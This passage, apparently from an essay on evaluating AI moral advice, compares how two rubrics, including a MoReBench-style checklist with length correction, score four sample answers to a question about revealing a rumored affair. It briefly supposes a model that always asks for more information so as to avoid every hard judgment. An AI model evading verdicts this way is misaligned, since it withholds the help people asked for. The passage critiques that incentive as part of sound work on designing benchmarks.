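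| Answer | Analytic quality | Breadth | Depth | Decisiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 60 | 30 | 40 | 90 | 50 |
| Hedged | 60 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 44 |
| Caveated | 70 | 60 | 60 | 80 | 67 |
| Withheld verdict | 30 | 60 | 20 | 5 | 21 |

One very low score lowers a geometric mean more than it lowers an ordinary average. The withheld verdict would average 29, but its geometric mean is 21 because its decisiveness score is near zero.

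The second table applies an invented checklist in the style of *MoReBench*, whose checklists have at least 20 criteria. An answer earns points for each positive criterion it meets and each negative criterion it avoids. Its score is the percentage of the 14 available points that it earns.

| Criterion (weight) | Assertive | Hedged | Caveated | Withheld verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why the friend would benefit from knowing (+3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
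| Says that the colleague could be mistaken and suggests checking (+3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Names a consideration against telling (+2) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Explains when that consideration should win (+2) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Recommends an action (+2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Treats the affair as an established fact (−2) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Score** | **36** | **50** | **64** | **29** |
| **Score adjusted for length** | **36** | **50** | **35** | **29** |

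The assertive answer scores higher than the hedged one on the first rubric but lower on the second. On the second rubric, the hedged answer gains points for only one of its three hedges, the word "possibly", which keeps it from treating a colleague's rumor as fact.

The last row follows *MoReBench*'s stricter scoring, which divides a model's average score by its average length. The caveated answer has 50 words and the others have 27 each, so adjusting its score of 64 to 27 words gives 35, and it falls from first place to third. *MoReBench* applies this correction to a whole set of answers rather than to a single one, but a model that always wrote this way would fare the same. Under this rule, a caveat that makes an answer 10% longer must raise its score by 10% to keep the adjusted score from falling.

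### Choosing what to reward

Scoring decisiveness is useful because the woman has to do something, even if it is only to stay silent. It also stops an adviser from earning points for breadth by listing everyone's views. But speed and directness aren't good in themselves, and the definition makes it easy to confuse a firm recommendation with a firm tone. A rater could record the recommendation and the certainty separately, and penalize certainty only when the reasons don't support it.

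Advice often depends on facts the person hasn't mentioned, so it makes sense to reward an adviser for noticing missing information. None of the four answers suggests finding out how the colleague knows. But almost any question could use more information, and a model that always asked for it could avoid every hard judgment. A better criterion would give credit only for noticing missing information that could change the verdict. "Ask your colleague how they know, and tell your friend if they saw it themselves" would meet that criterion and still give the woman something to do.

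A detailed checklist can be neutral about the verdict. For *MoReBench*, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases, and the two sets scored almost the same (0.53 and 0.55). But checklists reward coverage. The criteria for identifying considerations and avoiding harm make up about 46% of the total, and an answer could meet most of them without weighing or recommending anything. Long answers have more chances to meet criteria, so *MoReBench* applies the length correction, but this also counts against useful caveats.

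*MoReBench* uses an automated judge to decide whether an answer meets each criterion. In its worst category, the judge scored 76 out of 100 on a measure of agreement with an expert's decisions. *MoReBench* doesn't report whether the judge's mistakes depend on tone. If the judge decided that "perhaps you should tell her" doesn't count as recommending an action, the hedged answer in the table above would lose two points and tie with the assertive one at 36.
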